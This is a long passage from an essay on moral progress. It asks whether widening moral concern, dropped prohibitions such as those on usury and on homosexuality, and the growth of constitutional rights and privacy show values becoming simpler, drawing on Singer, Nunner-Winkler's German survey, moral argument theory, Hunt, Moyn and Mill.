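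Many campaigners for women's suffrage also argued that women would bring something different to politics, such as a mother's concern for schools or the harm done by drink. This argument appeals to other values altogether, and it would lose its force if women voted exactly as men did.

Equal voting rights also didn't settle how men and women should treat each other in other respects. Buchanan and Powell point out that institutions can unfairly discount a group's interests even when nobody assigns the group an inferior status, and that legal equality may not be enough to correct this. An employer who promotes only people with twenty unbroken years of service applies the same rule to everyone but passes over most mothers. Objecting to this rule on grounds of equality requires a richer idea of equality than giving women the vote did.

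Sauer (2019) argues in *Butchering Benevolence* that sexist oppression persists in parts of India more because powerful men uphold burdensome norms based on disgust, such as those that stigmatize menstruating women, than because they exclude women from the moral community. Ending it would require people to stop being disgusted, and widening the moral circle would not help much, since the women are already in it.

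### Low standing or none

Past societies do seem to have given some people no moral standing. Singer quotes a Greek gravestone from the fifth century BC that praises Pythion of Megara for killing seven men and describes him as "having brought sorrow to no one among all men who dwell on earth". The seven men and their families evidently did not count. But women, servants and the poor usually had some standing, as did many foreigners, such as the guests whom Greek custom protected. For them, the change was mostly in how much they counted, which is depth in Ruiz's terms.

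This objection applies more to the image of a circle than to Singer's mechanism. Someone who says that her interests count double owes others a reason, just as someone who says that theirs don't count does, and "because they are mine" is no better an answer in her case. Buchanan and Powell accordingly call both kinds of change "inclusivist", whether more beings gain moral standing or more gain the highest status.

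The objection matters more for simplicity. If a society raises the weight it gives foreigners' interests from a tenth to half of what it gives its own members' interests, a description of its values still has to include a separate weight for foreigners. Its values could therefore stay just as complex through a long period of growing concern for outsiders, and become simpler only when the weights were equal.

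### Gods, ancestors and the unborn

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern argues that the moral circle's expansion looks so steady because people ignore everything that has dropped out of it. The Greeks gave treasure to their gods and consulted oracles on matters of state. Around the ancient Mediterranean, families fed their dead through tubes set into the graves. Modern societies do very little of this, but believers in the expanding circle don't count this decline as a narrowing, because they don't think anybody lost anything.

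Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's reply to someone who said that the English must once have had a different morality, since they used to put witches to death. Lewis answered that we stopped because we no longer believe there are witches, and that nobody would call a man humane for setting no mousetraps if he thought there were no mice in the house. Likewise, a woman who stops sacrificing to Apollo because she no longer believes in him may care about the same things as before. Her loss of belief doesn't by itself change the description length of her values, because the stranger who reads the instructions already knows which gods exist.

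This reply seems largely right about the gods. Gwern objects that disbelief cannot be the whole explanation, because most people still call themselves religious and yet let profitable building go ahead on sacred ground. But many of them presumably now believe that God does not mind, which is also a change of belief.

The dead are a harder case. Some of the old concern for them depended on beliefs that many people have given up, such as that the dead need food or can harm the living. But nobody doubts that the dead existed and had wishes about what should happen after they died. Gwern points out that rich people could once endow prayers for their souls in perpetuity, or bar their heirs from marrying Catholics, while modern law forbids many perpetual arrangements. Manufacturers ground Egyptian mummies into brown paint, knowing what they were. The dead still matter to us, since courts enforce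 wills and most people would be shocked by a grave robbery. But they seem to matter less than they once did, for reasons that have little to do with beliefs about what exists. A lawmaker who refuses to let a dead person's wishes bind an estate for ever may simply think that the needs of the living outweigh those wishes.

Moral protection of newborns and foetuses has both expanded and narrowed. Rome's Twelve Tables required a father to kill a badly deformed newborn immediately. Early Christians banned infanticide but, according to Gwern, seem to have permitted abortion, although many dissented. The Catholic Church now condemns abortion as murder, while many states allow it. Gwern suggests that if we deny that a foetus is human, Lewis's reply applies and only a belief about the facts has changed.

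The moral standing of a foetus does not seem to be only a question of fact. Two people can agree on all the embryology and still disagree about abortion, because they disagree about which of those facts gives a being moral standing.

A strong concern for one's own descendants may have given way to a weaker concern for everyone's. In many societies, families held land in trust for their ancestors and descendants. Gwern quotes a Nigerian chief of the early twentieth century who thought of land as the property of one huge family, most of whose members had already died or had yet to be born. A modern owner can sell the family farm for a good price, yet more people now accept that they owe something to future generations in general. Changed beliefs about what exists do not explain this change, since people have always expected that there would be descendants.

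Buchanan and Powell accept that the circle of moral concern sometimes shrinks, and they count it as progress when people stop protecting sacred objects at the expense of beings who can suffer. They add that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one.

Anyone who uses Lewis's reply to discount the contractions must also apply it to the expansions. Some of what looks like wider concern may be the same concern in easier circumstances. For example, the United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades. Gwern doubts that this is mercy and thinks it more likely that Americans feel safe, because no traitor could now open the country to an invader.

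### Who counts and what counts

Many moral changes do not give standing to new beings. Sauer gives the example of life insurance, which people once found morally repugnant. No new beings gained standing when they stopped. Sauer, like Buchanan and Powell, therefore treats expansion as one kind of moral progress among several. In *My first paper is out!*, Ruiz (2026) presents the point as a dilemma. If "expanding the circle" means giving standing to beings who had none, it leaves out these other changes. If we broaden the phrase to cover them, it becomes another name for moral progress and no longer explains anything. Expansion may well still have been the most important kind of change.

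People who agree about who counts morally can also disagree about what they owe them. Buchanan and Powell observe that liberal cosmopolitans and liberal nationalists both hold that all human beings have equal moral worth. The two groups disagree about what equal worth requires, for example whether a government may spend more on its own poor than on much poorer people abroad.

In 1981 Singer thought impartiality could settle such questions because it led to a single principle: give equal weight to everyone's interests and satisfy as many preferences as possible, allowing for their strength. He argued by elimination. Suppose someone proposes another rule, such as never to lie. If she recommends it because it is good for everybody, then the rule rests on everybody's interests. If she says it is simply right, she has to explain how moral facts could exist independently of what anyone wants, and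 Singer thought nobody had a plausible explanation. Without one, the rule is only her preference, and we should weigh it with everyone else's.

Singer withdrew this argument in the 2011 afterword. He now says that if there are no moral truths, the claim that my interests matter no more than yours is not true either, and is just another preference. Even people who accept that claim need not accept the rest of the argument. Someone may believe that it is always wrong to push a stranger to his death, however many lives it would save, even if her own is one of them. She makes no exceptions and gives herself no special importance. Singer turned to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought three moral axioms were self-evident. They require us to treat like cases alike, to care equally about every part of our own lives, and to regard anyone else's good as much as our own.

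Only the axiom that like cases should be treated alike resembles the reasoning people used to remove the exceptions for women and foreigners, and it can apply to any rule. A person with twelve basic concerns can extend each of them to all of humanity without reducing their number.

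## Which prohibitions have been dropped, and which arguments won?

Dropping a rule may change a society's values more than extending it to new beings does, because people may also lose the concern behind the rule. In demoralization, people come to see conduct they once thought wrong as morally neutral. Buchanan and Powell note that Enlightenment thinkers emphasized this kind of progress because they wanted to free people from irrational and sometimes destructive norms. Buchanan and Powell's examples include lending at interest, premarital sex and sex between people of the same sex. Some of these changes did not require anyone to give up a basic concern.

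### Lending at interest

Medieval Christian theologians condemned any charge for a loan, however small. They usually pictured the borrower as a poor man whose harvest had failed, and thought that charging him took advantage of his need. Many also followed Aristotle in thinking that money is barren. Coins don't multiply as cattle do, so a lender who wants back more than he lent seems to be taking something his money didn't produce.

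These objections don't fit a merchant who borrows 100 florins to buy wool and then sells it for 150. He can repay 110 and still be better off, and the lender has given up the chance to buy the wool himself. As trade grew, Church lawyers came to accept some compensation for a lender's lost profit. In a letter usually dated to 1545, the Protestant reformer John Calvin defended moderate interest but still objected to taking it from the poor. Anyone who opposed exploitation and understood commercial loans could have reached the same conclusion, so this part of the change passes the derivability test. The concern about exploitation survived. Britain, for example, has limited what payday lenders may charge since 2015.

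Facts about commerce could not refute every argument against interest. Some theologians said that a lender sells time, which belongs to God, and others disapproved of anyone growing rich without working. Hardly anyone now judges a mortgage this way, so a minor concern may have disappeared along with the factual mistake. But perhaps the theologians were only looking for more support for a ban they accepted on other grounds. Many Muslims still regard interest as forbidden, so the demoralization is far from universal.

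### Sex and marriage in three generations

The rule against sex before marriage had an obvious purpose when contraception was unreliable and an unmarried mother might have no way to support her child. Circumstances have since changed, so the same concern for mothers and children now leads to a laxer rule, without anyone having had to correct a factual belief. But people also applied the rule to widows of sixty, who could not become pregnant. They may have valued chastity for its own sake, or thought that a rule without exceptions was easier to enforce.

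Better evidence comes from Germany. The sociologist Gertrud Nunner-Winkler's *Relativismus als Übergangsphänomen* (2010) describes a study of three age groups, 20 to 30, 40 to 50 and 65 to 75, with a hundred people in each. Researchers asked them what they understood by morality and then had them judge 25 kinds of conduct. Almost half of the oldest group, but fewer than a fifth of the youngest, identified morality with the regulation of sex. The older people's examples of immorality included living together without being married. Nunner-Winkler concludes that they considered sexual restraint good in itself. If she is right, many of the oldest group had a basic concern for chastity that most of the youngest don't share.

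Seventy percent of the oldest generation rejected homosexuality outright, and some called it sinful, unnatural, sick or disgusting. Ninety percent of the youngest accepted it, with remarks such as "That's their decision."

Some of the older people's reasons depended on beliefs that could be mistaken. Calling homosexuality a sickness is a factual claim, which American psychiatrists abandoned in 1973. Calling it sinful usually means that God forbids it, and a believer who stops thinking so may still care just as much about obeying him. "Unnatural" is false if it means that other animals don't do it, and otherwise it mostly restates the objection. But a man who objects out of disgust has made no factual mistake, and he could learn that homosexuality is not an illness and harms nobody and still be just as disgusted. Opposition fell so far that many people probably stopped treating disgust as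 a moral reason, at least in this case. The acceptance of same-sex relations is therefore a better example of losing a basic concern than the acceptance of lending at interest.

The age groups differed substantially on 22 of the 25 items. Sixty-five percent of the oldest group condemned divorce, while the youngest agreed that it was acceptable. Eighty percent of the oldest and 40 percent of the youngest condemned mothers who go out to work. The younger people said that a father, a grandparent or a childminder could look after the children, and that there was nothing wrong with mothers working as long as the children didn't suffer. Both groups cared about the children but disagreed about what children need.

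Nunner-Winkler cites surveys from 26 European countries in the 1990s, in which people condemned extramarital affairs everywhere except Russia. The condemnation was strongest in very secular countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands, where sex before marriage was widely accepted. An affair usually involves deceiving somebody, so people in these countries seem to have dropped the rules about sex as such but kept the rule against betraying a spouse.

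Nunner-Winkler describes the resulting morality as narrower in content but wider in scope. On her account, people increasingly accept only those norms that everyone would agree to without knowing their own sex, skin colour or religion, an idea she takes from Rawls. Such norms forbid harming others, require people to fulfil the duties of their roles, and leave the rest to individual choice. They also protect strangers, whom traditional moralities often treated differently from insiders. A single survey can't rule out that people become stricter as they age, but German law had moved in the same direction as the young, for instance by allowing divorce whenever a marriage has broken down.

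The youngest group was also more willing to make exceptions. People of all ages condemned those who don't sort their rubbish for recycling. Two thirds of the oldest group could not imagine a situation in which they would judge differently, and one of them said there must be order, even if the collectors later mix everything together again. Two thirds of the youngest group allowed exceptions, such as when the containers are so far away that driving there burns more petrol than the sorting saves.

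The younger people's values may be simpler, even though their rule about sorting rubbish looks more complicated. A stranger who knew what sorting is for could work out their exceptions for himself, but he would have to be told that someone wants rubbish sorted even when it achieves nothing.

People can also stop calling a concern "moral" while still holding it. One participant, asked whether failing to sort rubbish was a moral matter, said it had nothing to do with morality and was simply irresponsible towards future generations. He still saw an obligation but rejected the word "morality", which many of the younger people associated with the Church and prudishness.

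### Moral argument theory

In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues offer an explanation of why some prohibitions weaken while others last. Their moral argument theory distinguishes individualizing arguments, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, from binding arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. Surveys suggest that nearly everyone finds individualizing arguments relevant, while only some people find binding arguments relevant too. The theory calls people who find both kinds relevant moral conservatives and everyone else moral liberals, whichever party they vote for.

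The arguments people can use depend on the opinion they are defending. Those who favour same-sex marriage typically appeal to fairness and liberty, while those who oppose it appeal to purity and authority. Acceptance therefore has what Strimling and colleagues call an argument advantage, meaning that individualizing arguments, such as those from fairness and liberty, support it better than they support the opposite opinion. When people argue, liberals are more likely to switch towards the advantaged opinion than away from it. Conservatives are equally open to both sides, so they move towards whichever opinion they hear defended more often, which becomes the advantaged one as liberals change their minds.

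The model has two equations for this. L and C are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and q is the share of liberals in the population, so the share of the whole population who hold it is p = qL + (1 − q)C. In each time step, a person has a probability d of hearing an argument for somebody else's opinion. If that opinion differs from her own, she switches with probability s. The exception is a liberal who holds the advantaged opinion, who switches with probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage, from 0 to 1.

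Liberals who switch to the advantaged opinion make up a share ds(1 − L)p of all liberals, and those who leave it make up (1 − a)dsL(1 − p). Subtracting and rearranging gives the change among liberals:

Lₜ₊₁ − Lₜ = ds[a(1 − Lₜ)pₜ − (1 − a)(1 − q)(Lₜ − Cₜ)]

The same calculation for conservatives, without the advantage, gives:

Cₜ₊₁ − Cₜ = dsq(Lₜ − Cₜ)

Suppose half the population is liberal, the argument advantage is 0.4, ds is 0.1, and half of each group starts with the advantaged opinion. In the first step, 2.5 percent of liberals switch to it and 1.5 percent leave it, so support among liberals rises from 50 to 51 percent. The first equation gives the same increase, 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01. Conservatives switch in equal numbers both ways, so their support stays at 50 percent. In the second step, conservatives hear the advantaged opinion slightly more often, and their support rises to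 50.05 percent. After ten steps, support is about 59 percent among liberals and 52 percent among conservatives.

If the population contains any liberals, the process stops only when everybody holds the advantaged opinion. Yet nobody in the model changes what they care about. A conservative who comes to accept same-sex marriage still finds purity as relevant as before. She changes her mind because she hears more arguments for acceptance than against it. A prohibition can therefore disappear without anyone losing a basic concern. To find out whether people care less about purity and authority, we need other evidence, such as changes in how often writers use the words for them.

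### Testing the theory on 33 issues

Strimling and colleagues tested the theory with data from two large international polling programmes in which some of the same moral questions have been repeated since the 1980s. They found 33 usable issues and 94 societies, though no society had data on every issue. For each issue, they estimated how much the odds of holding an opinion had changed per decade. For example, the odds of thinking homosexuality justifiable rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade, which would raise acceptance in a country from 20 percent to 32 percent over that time.

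To measure argument advantages, they recruited 965 people online in the United States and Greece. Each participant gave an opinion on an issue and rated how well various arguments applied to that opinion and to the opposite one. An argument advantage is the average rating of the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for one side minus the average for the other. Americans and Greeks gave nearly identical results.

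Opinion tended to move in the predicted direction. The researchers had registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose the most favourable one afterwards. It gave a correlation between argument advantage and change of 0.87 across ten issues from one polling programme and 0.54 across fifteen from the other. With all the data, the correlation across the 33 issues was 0.63. For binding arguments it was −0.65, which means that the opinions these arguments supported best tended to lose ground. This result partly overlaps with the first, because the two kinds of argument often favour opposite sides. Change was also faster in societies where people relied more heavily on individualizing arguments.

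The model's largest error was on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Individualizing arguments strongly favour this, with an advantage of 0.47, but support for it fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people grew more worried about the economic and social consequences as migration increased, and the model does not account for changing circumstances. Appeals to national loyalty may also have persuaded some people. Few of the 33 issues bear so directly on how much outsiders count, and opinion on this one moved against Singer's expanding circle.

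The theory also wrongly predicted how views on parents beating their children would change. Individualizing arguments support the view that parents may not beat their children, but across 35 countries the odds of a person thinking such beating justifiable rose by about 15 percent per decade. Some countries had only two polls to compare, so the trend may not last, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people were persuaded by the kind of reasoning that led the father in the earlier example to stop smacking his son.

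The theory predicts the direction of change less well than the correlations suggest. On the estimates from all the data, opinion moved towards the better-justified side on 19 issues and away from it on 11. On the remaining three, either the advantage or the change was zero to two decimal places. The theory was right on 16 of the 22 issues that concern sex, family or the taking of life. On the other 11, which include lying and helping friends who are less well off, it was right on only three: soft drugs, protest marches and protest meetings. The correlations are high because the largest changes, such as those on homosexuality and gender roles, went in the predicted direction, while many of the changes it failed to predict were small. The theory seems to account well for how sexual and family norms loosened, but much less well for moral change in general.

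### Do the arguments persuade people?

A correlation between arguments and trends doesn't show that the arguments caused the trends. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested the central assumption with an experiment. They asked Americans to rate their agreement with nine positions from −100 to 100. They then randomly assigned people to read a short individualizing argument for each position, a binding argument for each, or nothing, and asked for the ratings again a week after the first round. The final sample was 375 people.

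The individualizing argument for universal healthcare, for instance, was that everyone should have access to the doctors and medicine they need. The binding argument was that universal healthcare would purify America of infectious diseases and keep the country strong. The results below are averages over the nine positions.

| Change in agreement | No argument | Binding argument | Individualizing argument |
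|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |

Individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives by about nine points compared with no argument. Binding arguments moved conservatives almost as far but had no clear effect on liberals. The theory depends on this difference, but the effects are small on a 200-point scale, and Jansson and Strimling measured them right after people read the arguments, so nobody knows whether they lasted. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, and in one, liberals also responded to binding language when it supported a liberal position.

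Individualizing arguments can also support prohibitions. Jansson and Strimling used one for banning pornography, on the grounds that the business exploits women, and another for stopping a speaker who claims that Black people are genetically inferior. A society that cared only about harm, fairness and liberty could adopt new prohibitions as well as drop old ones.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, looked for the same asymmetry in everyday life. In two large American surveys, liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold the more liberal opinion on moral issues. Among conservatives, how often they discussed it made little difference. This is consistent with the theory, but people with firm liberal opinions may simply enjoy discussing them more.

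### Countries have moved apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries have become less alike in their values, though one might expect them to become more alike if the same arguments have the advantage everywhere. They analysed the answers that about 406,000 people in 76 countries gave to 40 World Values Survey questions between 1981 and 2022. The spread of national averages grew on 27 of the questions. It grew most on whether homosexuality is justifiable, where it more than doubled, and also grew considerably on prostitution, euthanasia and the importance of obedience in children.

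Between Australia's first survey and its most recent one, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent. In Pakistan, it rose from 32 to 49 percent. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

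Moral argument theory can explain some of this. Because opinion changes faster where there are more moral liberals, two countries that start at the same level will diverge before the slower one catches up. Jackson and Medvedev also found that the divergence slowed in later decades, as it would if the leading countries had fewer people left to persuade. But the theory can't easily explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more. Growing wealth isn't a full explanation either. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from similar levels, yet the gap between their views on homosexuality widened by half.

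Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023), a press release about the same polling programme, describes humanity as still on a path of "emancipatory moral progress despite persistent cultural differences". This is compatible with the divergence, because the world average can rise while countries spread out around it. But the divergence makes it risky to treat the Western record as a sign of where everyone's values would end up. Countries may be moving towards the same values at different speeds or towards different values, and forty years of polls are too short to tell.

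### Harm, fairness and liberty

Where prohibitions have been dropped, especially those on sex and marriage, people seem to rely less on purity and authority and more on harm, fairness and liberty. If a society went from all six concerns to these three, its values would be much simpler. That would support the hypothesis that reflection simplifies values, but only down to a short list, because the surveys give no evidence that the three are merging into one.

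Arguments about harm, unequal treatment and liberty often conflict. A ban on racist speeches protects people from harm and unequal treatment but restricts the speaker's liberty. The measure of argument advantage does not show these conflicts, because it averages the three kinds of argument into a single number. Allowing euthanasia has an advantage of only 0.19, presumably because liberty favours it while the rule against killing counts against it. Two issues could have the same small advantage, one because people have little to say about it and the other because strong arguments cancel out.

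The three headings are also broad. Strimling and colleagues' examples of harm arguments include not causing emotional suffering, not killing, not being cruel, and caring for the weak. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill a person painlessly in his sleep, even if nobody would miss him, is not objecting to suffering. She may have two basic concerns, one about killing and one about suffering, that the researchers count as one.

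Debates can also become more complicated as a prohibition weakens. Nunner-Winkler describes how people once argued about abortion mainly in terms of the foetus's right to life. The women's movement then introduced a woman's right to decide, Americans argued about citizens' privacy, and more recently others have objected to selecting against disabled children. Someone who takes all these arguments seriously has more to weigh than her grandparents did, whether or not any of the arguments raises a new basic concern.

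The international polls could easily miss a new concern. Researchers can only measure a trend on a question they have asked at least twice, which favours matters people already disputed decades ago. Two thirds of the 33 issues are about sex, family or the taking of life, and none is about animals, pollution or privacy. The model holds the arguments on each issue fixed, so it leaves out any new argument people might think of. The people who rated the arguments chose from a list based on the same six concerns, plus "some other reason". A rater who objected to something because it wronged future generations, as the German did about the rubbish, would have had to call it harm or unfairness, or choose "some other reason".

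## Are rights and privacy new values or applications of old ones?

A list of rights might record a new concern that the polls would miss. A right is a claim on other people, who wrong its holder if they ignore it. In 1689 the English Bill of Rights confirmed what Parliament called ancient rights, which came from English law and belonged to the English. John Locke argued in the same period that all people have natural rights, including life, liberty and property, even without a government. The American and French declarations of 1776 and 1789 made such rights the basis of government. In 1948 the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose thirty articles also include social rights, such as rights to schooling, medical care and paid holidays. Later agreements covered the rights of particular groups, among them women, children, disabled people and indigenous peoples,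 and a few countries have since given rights to rivers and ecosystems.

Several historians discussed in *Beyond the Search for Origins* (Jiménez Botta, 2026), a review of recent historical work, reject the idea that new values emerged in sequence, with liberty first, then welfare, then the interests of groups. People were already arguing about the rights of the poor in the eighteenth century. Social rights lost credibility in France in the 1790s partly because the revolutionaries never found the money to pay for them, and some enemies of the Revolution appealed to social rights too.

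### Counting rights in constitutions

Law and Versteeg (2011), in *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism*, checked the written constitutions of 188 countries from 1946 to 2006 against a list of 56 rights. The average constitution had 19 of them in 1946 and 33 in 2006. Civil, social and group rights all became more common, while a few others, such as the right to bear arms and the protection of foetuses, became rarer. Summary, Judgment's *three trends in constitutional rights protection* gives a later count, in which the average rose from 20 in 1946 to 42 in 2016.

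Many of these rights don't express a separate basic concern, so the figures are weaker evidence for the elaboration hypothesis than they would otherwise be. Ten of the 56 are about courts and trials, including the right to a lawyer, the right to appeal and the presumption of innocence. Someone who wanted to keep innocent people out of prison, and who knew how police and prosecutors sometimes behave, could work out most of the ten.

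Some added rights make a society's values simpler. The share of constitutions that contained women's rights rose from 35 percent in 1946 to 91 percent in 2006. Law and Versteeg count both maternity leave and equality between men and women as women's rights. An equality clause therefore adds a right to their count, although it removes an exception from the existing rules.

Constitutions are also an uncertain guide to what anyone values. *Getting to Rights* (2013) presents evidence that drafters follow international documents, starting with the Universal Declaration, whether or not their countries are legally required to. Law and Versteeg point out that a government can win approval abroad by adopting the standard rights. A hurried drafter may also copy many rights from a neighbouring country without caring about most of them. In *Unpopular Constitutionalism*, Versteeg compared the constitutions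 of ninety countries with nearly half a million survey answers and concluded that constitutions do not express citizens' values in the way most people suppose.

On Law and Versteeg's measure, the average similarity between two constitutions fell slightly, from 0.377 to 0.352, where 1 means that both contain exactly the same provisions. They also found that constitutions were dividing into two clusters. One emphasizes protection from the state, especially from detention and bodily harm, and the other gives the state wide powers and responsibilities.

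### Did human rights begin in 1776 or in the 1970s?

Hunt (2007), in *Inventing Human Rights*, argues that today's human rights continue those of the eighteenth century. The French declaration of 1789 opens with "Men are born and remain free and equal in rights", and the Universal Declaration opens with nearly the same words. Hunt thinks human rights must be natural, equal and universal, and that rights first acquired all three qualities in politics between 1689 and 1776, when the rights of freeborn Englishmen became the rights of men in general.

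Neither side in the eighteenth-century debate over declarations of rights thought it was inventing a value. Edmund Burke, who attacked the French declaration, wrote that there were no discoveries to make in morality. The marquis de Condorcet, who admired the American one, described the rights in it as sacred but long forgotten.

Hunt herself thinks people had come to see one another as separate individuals with similar inner lives, and she gives novels much of the credit. One reader of Rousseau's *Julie* (1761) reported that he had howled like an animal when the heroine died. In her view, such books taught people to feel for characters of another class, sex or nation.

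After the French had declared the rights of all men, they found it hard to exclude particular groups. In January 1790 the National Assembly voted, by 374 to 224, to confirm the rights of the mainly Sephardic Jews of southern France. Deputies from the east objected that the Jews of their own region would have to be given rights next, and those Jews gained them in September 1791. Free men of colour gained equal political rights in 1792. A later assembly abolished slavery in the colonies in 1794, but only after a huge revolt in what is now Haiti. Women gained the right to inherit and to divorce, but not to vote.

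On Hunt's account, much of the growth of rights came from applying one principle to more people, as the simplification hypothesis predicts. But Hunt also says that people's sense of what the rights are keeps changing, not just their sense of who has them.

The historian Samuel Moyn thinks the continuity is largely an illusion. In a review of Hunt's book for The Nation, he compares the eighteenth-century rights of man to the work of Thomas Edison, who created some of the conditions for the internet but did not invent it. He argues that people in the eighteenth century claimed these rights as citizens of a nation and fought for them by revolution, whereas human rights now protect individuals against states, and people in other countries try to enforce them through publicity and international law. He also objects that Hunt says little about property and never mentions the right to work, which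 first appeared during the French Revolution.

Moyn (2010), in *The Last Utopia*, dates the human rights revolution to the 1970s, when many people in the West had lost faith in communism and were disappointed with the new states that had replaced the colonial empires. The United Nations had named 1968 its International Human Rights Year and held a conference in Tehran, where delegates presented decolonization as the main achievement so far. Crowds from Paris to Berkeley demanded a better world that year, but according to Moyn nobody outside the conference thought of it as a world governed by human rights. In 1977 the *New York Times* printed the phrase "human rights" nearly five times as often as in any earlier year. In *The End of Human Rights History* (2016), Moyn accepts that all the causes of this revolution deserve study, but insists that historians must still rank them, and says that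 the 1970s may matter more than distant precedents.

Moyn's argument is mostly about a movement and its methods. An American who wrote letters for Amnesty International in 1977 on behalf of a prisoner in Chile was doing something that hardly anybody did in 1789. But someone in 1789 who objected to jailing people for their opinions, and who cared about foreigners, would have understood the purpose of the letters as soon as they heard how the letters worked. The New Republic's review of *The Last Utopia* similarly objects that earlier campaigners also wanted people to care about the torments of distant strangers. We therefore can't infer the age of the concerns behind the movement from the date it began. Showing that the concerns are old would also not show that they are few, since five separate ones could all go back to 1789.

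### Mill's derivation of rights from utility

John Stuart Mill tried to show that a single concern lies behind all rights. In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that a person has a right to something when society ought to protect their possession of it. The only reason he can give for this protection is general utility, meaning everyone's happiness. A man who earns £300 a year in his profession has a right to compete fairly, but he has no right to the £300, because nobody has to make sure he earns it. If he owns £10,000 of government stock at 3 percent, he does have a right to £300 a year, because society has taken on an obligation to pay him.

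Rights seem more binding than ordinary considerations of utility, and Mill explains this by the importance of security. People can replace or do without most goods, but not security, since nothing we have is worth much if a stronger person may take it a moment later. Mill adds that people, like other animals, want to retaliate against anyone who hurts them, and that this desire gives the sense of injustice its force. As a result, rights feel different in kind from other considerations of utility, although the difference is a large one of degree.

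Mill also uses disagreements about justice to support his view. Some people in his day thought it unjust to punish a man as an example to others. Others thought it unjust to punish an adult for his own good, and the reformer Robert Owen thought it unjust to punish criminals at all, because their upbringing and circumstances had made them criminals. Each relied on a maxim that the others found hard to deny. Mill thought that only utility could decide between such maxims. If he is right, a person who consults utility whenever her maxims conflict can treat them as useful rules rather than basic concerns. A pluralist would answer that she may be able to weigh one maxim against another without any further principle.

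Social rights also fit Mill's account, although he put generosity outside justice because nobody in particular can claim it. A kind neighbour can feed a hungry man today, but a right to poor relief also lets him count on bread next week. Once a country can afford to feed everyone, an old concern for the poor and some facts about taxes and administration are enough to justify making relief a right instead of leaving it to charity.

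The usual objection to Mill is that rights protect people even where violating them would do more good. Suppose a mob will kill five people unless the sheriff hangs somebody for a murder, and he could frame a tramp who has no family. Mill can reply that nobody is safe in a town whose sheriff does such things. But suppose the sheriff knows the truth will never come out and he will never face such a choice again. Then the hanging leaves the town as secure as before, and four more people live. Most people still think he must not do it and that he would be wronging the tramp.

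A utilitarian can answer that sheriffs are rarely as certain as they think, and that a town does best with a sheriff who would never consider the idea. This is a good reason to teach sheriffs to respect rights, but it does not explain why the tramp has a complaint when the sheriff happens to be right. The utilitarian may instead give up the judgment about the tramp, as Singer gave up his judgment about the footbridge.

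Adding respect for rights to the list of things worth promoting doesn't rule out hanging the tramp. The mob would violate five people's rights and the sheriff only one person's, so someone who wanted as few violations as possible would still hang him. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights instead limit what we may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights.

If the objection succeeds, rights rest on at least one basic concern besides utility, but perhaps on only one. Mill himself lists sacrificing a person for other people's benefit without his consent among the injustices that everybody acknowledges. A concern that nobody be used in this way covers the tramp and also rules out slavery and forced medical experiments. Together with concern for everyone's welfare and equal treatment, and a good deal of knowledge about how governments behave, it could produce most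 of the 33 rights in the average constitution. None of these concerns was new in 1946. The growth of rights is therefore weak evidence for elaboration, but it doesn't show that a single principle would be enough.

### Sexual harassment

New concepts, like new rights, can make an old concern look new. The term "sexual harassment" came into use in about 1975, when women at Cornell University took up the case of Carmita Wood. She had left her job there because a professor kept groping her, and the authorities refused her unemployment benefit on the grounds that she had left for personal reasons. Yet Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), one of the novels Hunt discusses, is about a servant whose employer tries to seduce her, and readers sympathized with the servant.

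Their reasons were partly different from ours. Richardson subtitled the book *Virtue Rewarded*. Pamela defends her chastity against her employer, and her reward is to marry him. On the modern view, his conduct is wrong because he uses her need for wages to pressure her, and because men in similar jobs seldom face this. Anyone who already objected to coercion and unequal treatment could have derived that view from the facts about bosses and wages. The term helped people see that many separate incidents were of one kind, and Wood could have written it on her form. It does not seem to have added a basic concern, and the modern objection no longer depends on valuing chastity.

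### The right to privacy

Privacy is a harder case, because people object to invasions of privacy even when they can't point to any other harm. The legal argument for a right to privacy began in 1890 with two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. Until recently, cameras had been so bulky and slow that people had to sit for a portrait, and they could sue the photographer for breaking their agreement if he sold copies without permission. By 1890, hand-held cameras let strangers take pictures without asking, and newspapers were eager for gossip. In one case that year, someone in a theatre box used a flash to photograph the actress Marion Manola on stage in tights without her consent.

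In *The Right to Privacy*, Warren and Brandeis found gaps in all the existing legal protections. Libel law covered false statements that damage a reputation, but gossip may be true. Contract law bound only people who had made an agreement. The closest protection was a rule against publishing other people's private letters. In their example, a man writes to his son that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. A stranger who gets hold of the letter may not print it or report what it says. The sentence has no literary value, so they argued that the law was really protecting the man's control over whether the public learns this fact. They thought the same principle should protect people from cameras.

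Warren and Brandeis presented privacy as a new right based on an old principle. They open their article by calling the full protection of person and property as old as the common law, then say that political, social and economic changes require new rights. American law later extended privacy protection well beyond gossip. Brandeis, by then a Supreme Court judge, argued in 1928 that the government should not be free to tap telephones without a warrant, and in 1965 the Court relied on a right to privacy when it struck down a ban on contraceptives. By Law and Versteeg's count, 83 percent of constitutions protected privacy in 1946 and 95 percent in 2006, but they counted protections for the home, letters, family life and personal data as one right.

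### Thomson's reduction and its critics

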